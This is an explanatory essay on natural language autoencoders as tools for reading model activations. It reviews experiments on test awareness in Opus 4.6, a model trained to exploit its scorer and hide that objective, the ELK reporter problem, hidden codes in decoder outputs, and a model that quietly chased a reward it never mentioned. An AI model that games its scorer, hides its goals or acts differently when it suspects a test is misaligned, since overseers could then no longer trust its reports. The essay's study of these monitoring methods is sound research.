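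These experiments come closest to reading a self-model when they check whether Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations.

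The researchers then made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them. Pushing the activations towards or away from a pattern associated with testing also moved the rate in the expected direction. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions track something real. But the decoder can miss signs that the model thinks it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model wrote about being tested more often than the decoder detected it.

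They also tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this objective. AI agents that investigated the model could identify the cause of its behavior with the decoder's help, without access to the training data. But the decoder had started as a copy of the same model, so it may have drawn partly on its own knowledge of the objective instead of reading it from the activations. A decoder for a later layer often mentioned the model's specific biases but never the scoring program.

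### Two decoders with the same training score

A decoder might give false reports even without deception, because ordinary training may fail to favour a truthful one, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. People train a reporter to answer questions about the diamond using the system's internal state. The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the system represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

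| What happens | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "It's safe" | "It's safe" | "It's safe" |
| A robber takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber takes it and shows the camera a false picture | "It's safe" | "It's gone" | "It's safe" |

People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand, like the first two. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so they have the same training error. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces their mistakes.

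This is much like a reasoning shortcut, except that the decoder has learned the wrong mapping. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The argument does not show that training will usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say direct translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case.

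The problem is harder for self-models. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, because people understand what a correct answer would be. It is less clear what makes "the taxi's goal is to reach the station" a correct description of a network. LatentQA takes its answers from instructions, so a decoder could learn to output what a reader of the instructions would expect. The output would then be wrong whenever training had given the network a different goal.

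### Does rebuilding the activations help?

A decoder that only simulates a person would leave out whatever the person can't see, so it should be hard to rebuild the activations from its descriptions. Several people proposed this idea when the Alignment Research Center invited solutions in early 2022. The center's *ELK prize results* groups it with other proposals to reward reports that are useful to a second AI.

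The Center also gave a counterexample in which the report contains a hidden code. A reporter could encode the activations in its choice of wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI could learn the code and rebuild the activations, while a person reading the report would learn nothing true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes of the first kind by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the exact wording carried little information. But these changes preserve the descriptions' claims, including any false ones.

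An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether activations could be reconstructed from false descriptions. The experimenters trained two decoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One started from Claude's normal summaries, and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately falsified.

| Starting descriptions | Variation recovered after training | Plausible claims after training |
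|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two decoders rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Even with normal summaries, training lowered the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

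One possible explanation is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word correctly, and that word accounts for much of the reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the second model could learn. Training did remove material that carried no information. When every starting description ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. The study used one small model and a fifth of the original training data, so a larger decoder might behave differently.

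A description can identify activations without telling a reader what they are about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in work by Slava Chalnev, descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the decoder at determining what kind of activations they were.

### Planted facts and edited descriptions

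Planted facts are a better test of content, because the experimenter knows what the decoder should output. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that play Taboo. Three models came from the same original, but each had learned a different secret word. When they processed identical text, a decoder trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each. Neither text inversion nor a simulation of a person who sees only the text can explain this. Because only the network changed, the decoder must have picked up something about the network.

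Decoders can also recover facts about the input that a model has trouble stating. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the language model Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings, the model answered more accurately from a few decoded descriptions than from the text itself.

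These tests weaken the objection by Christiano and colleagues but do not remove it. Experimenters can only plant facts that they can name and check, while the objection concerns states that people don't know how to label. A decoder might report a secret word correctly but give the answer a person would expect when the state is less familiar. Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to read, because narrow training can leave an obvious pattern in the activations. To try to prevent this, the Taboo models in Karvonen and colleagues' test were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation.

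Editing a decoder's description tests whether the model uses the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the decoder's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's real activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house".

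That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the system instructions told the model it would be rewarded for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The model was evidently acting on the information in the description. But that information came from the instructions, so the experiment does not show that the decoder can read a goal the model acquired in training.
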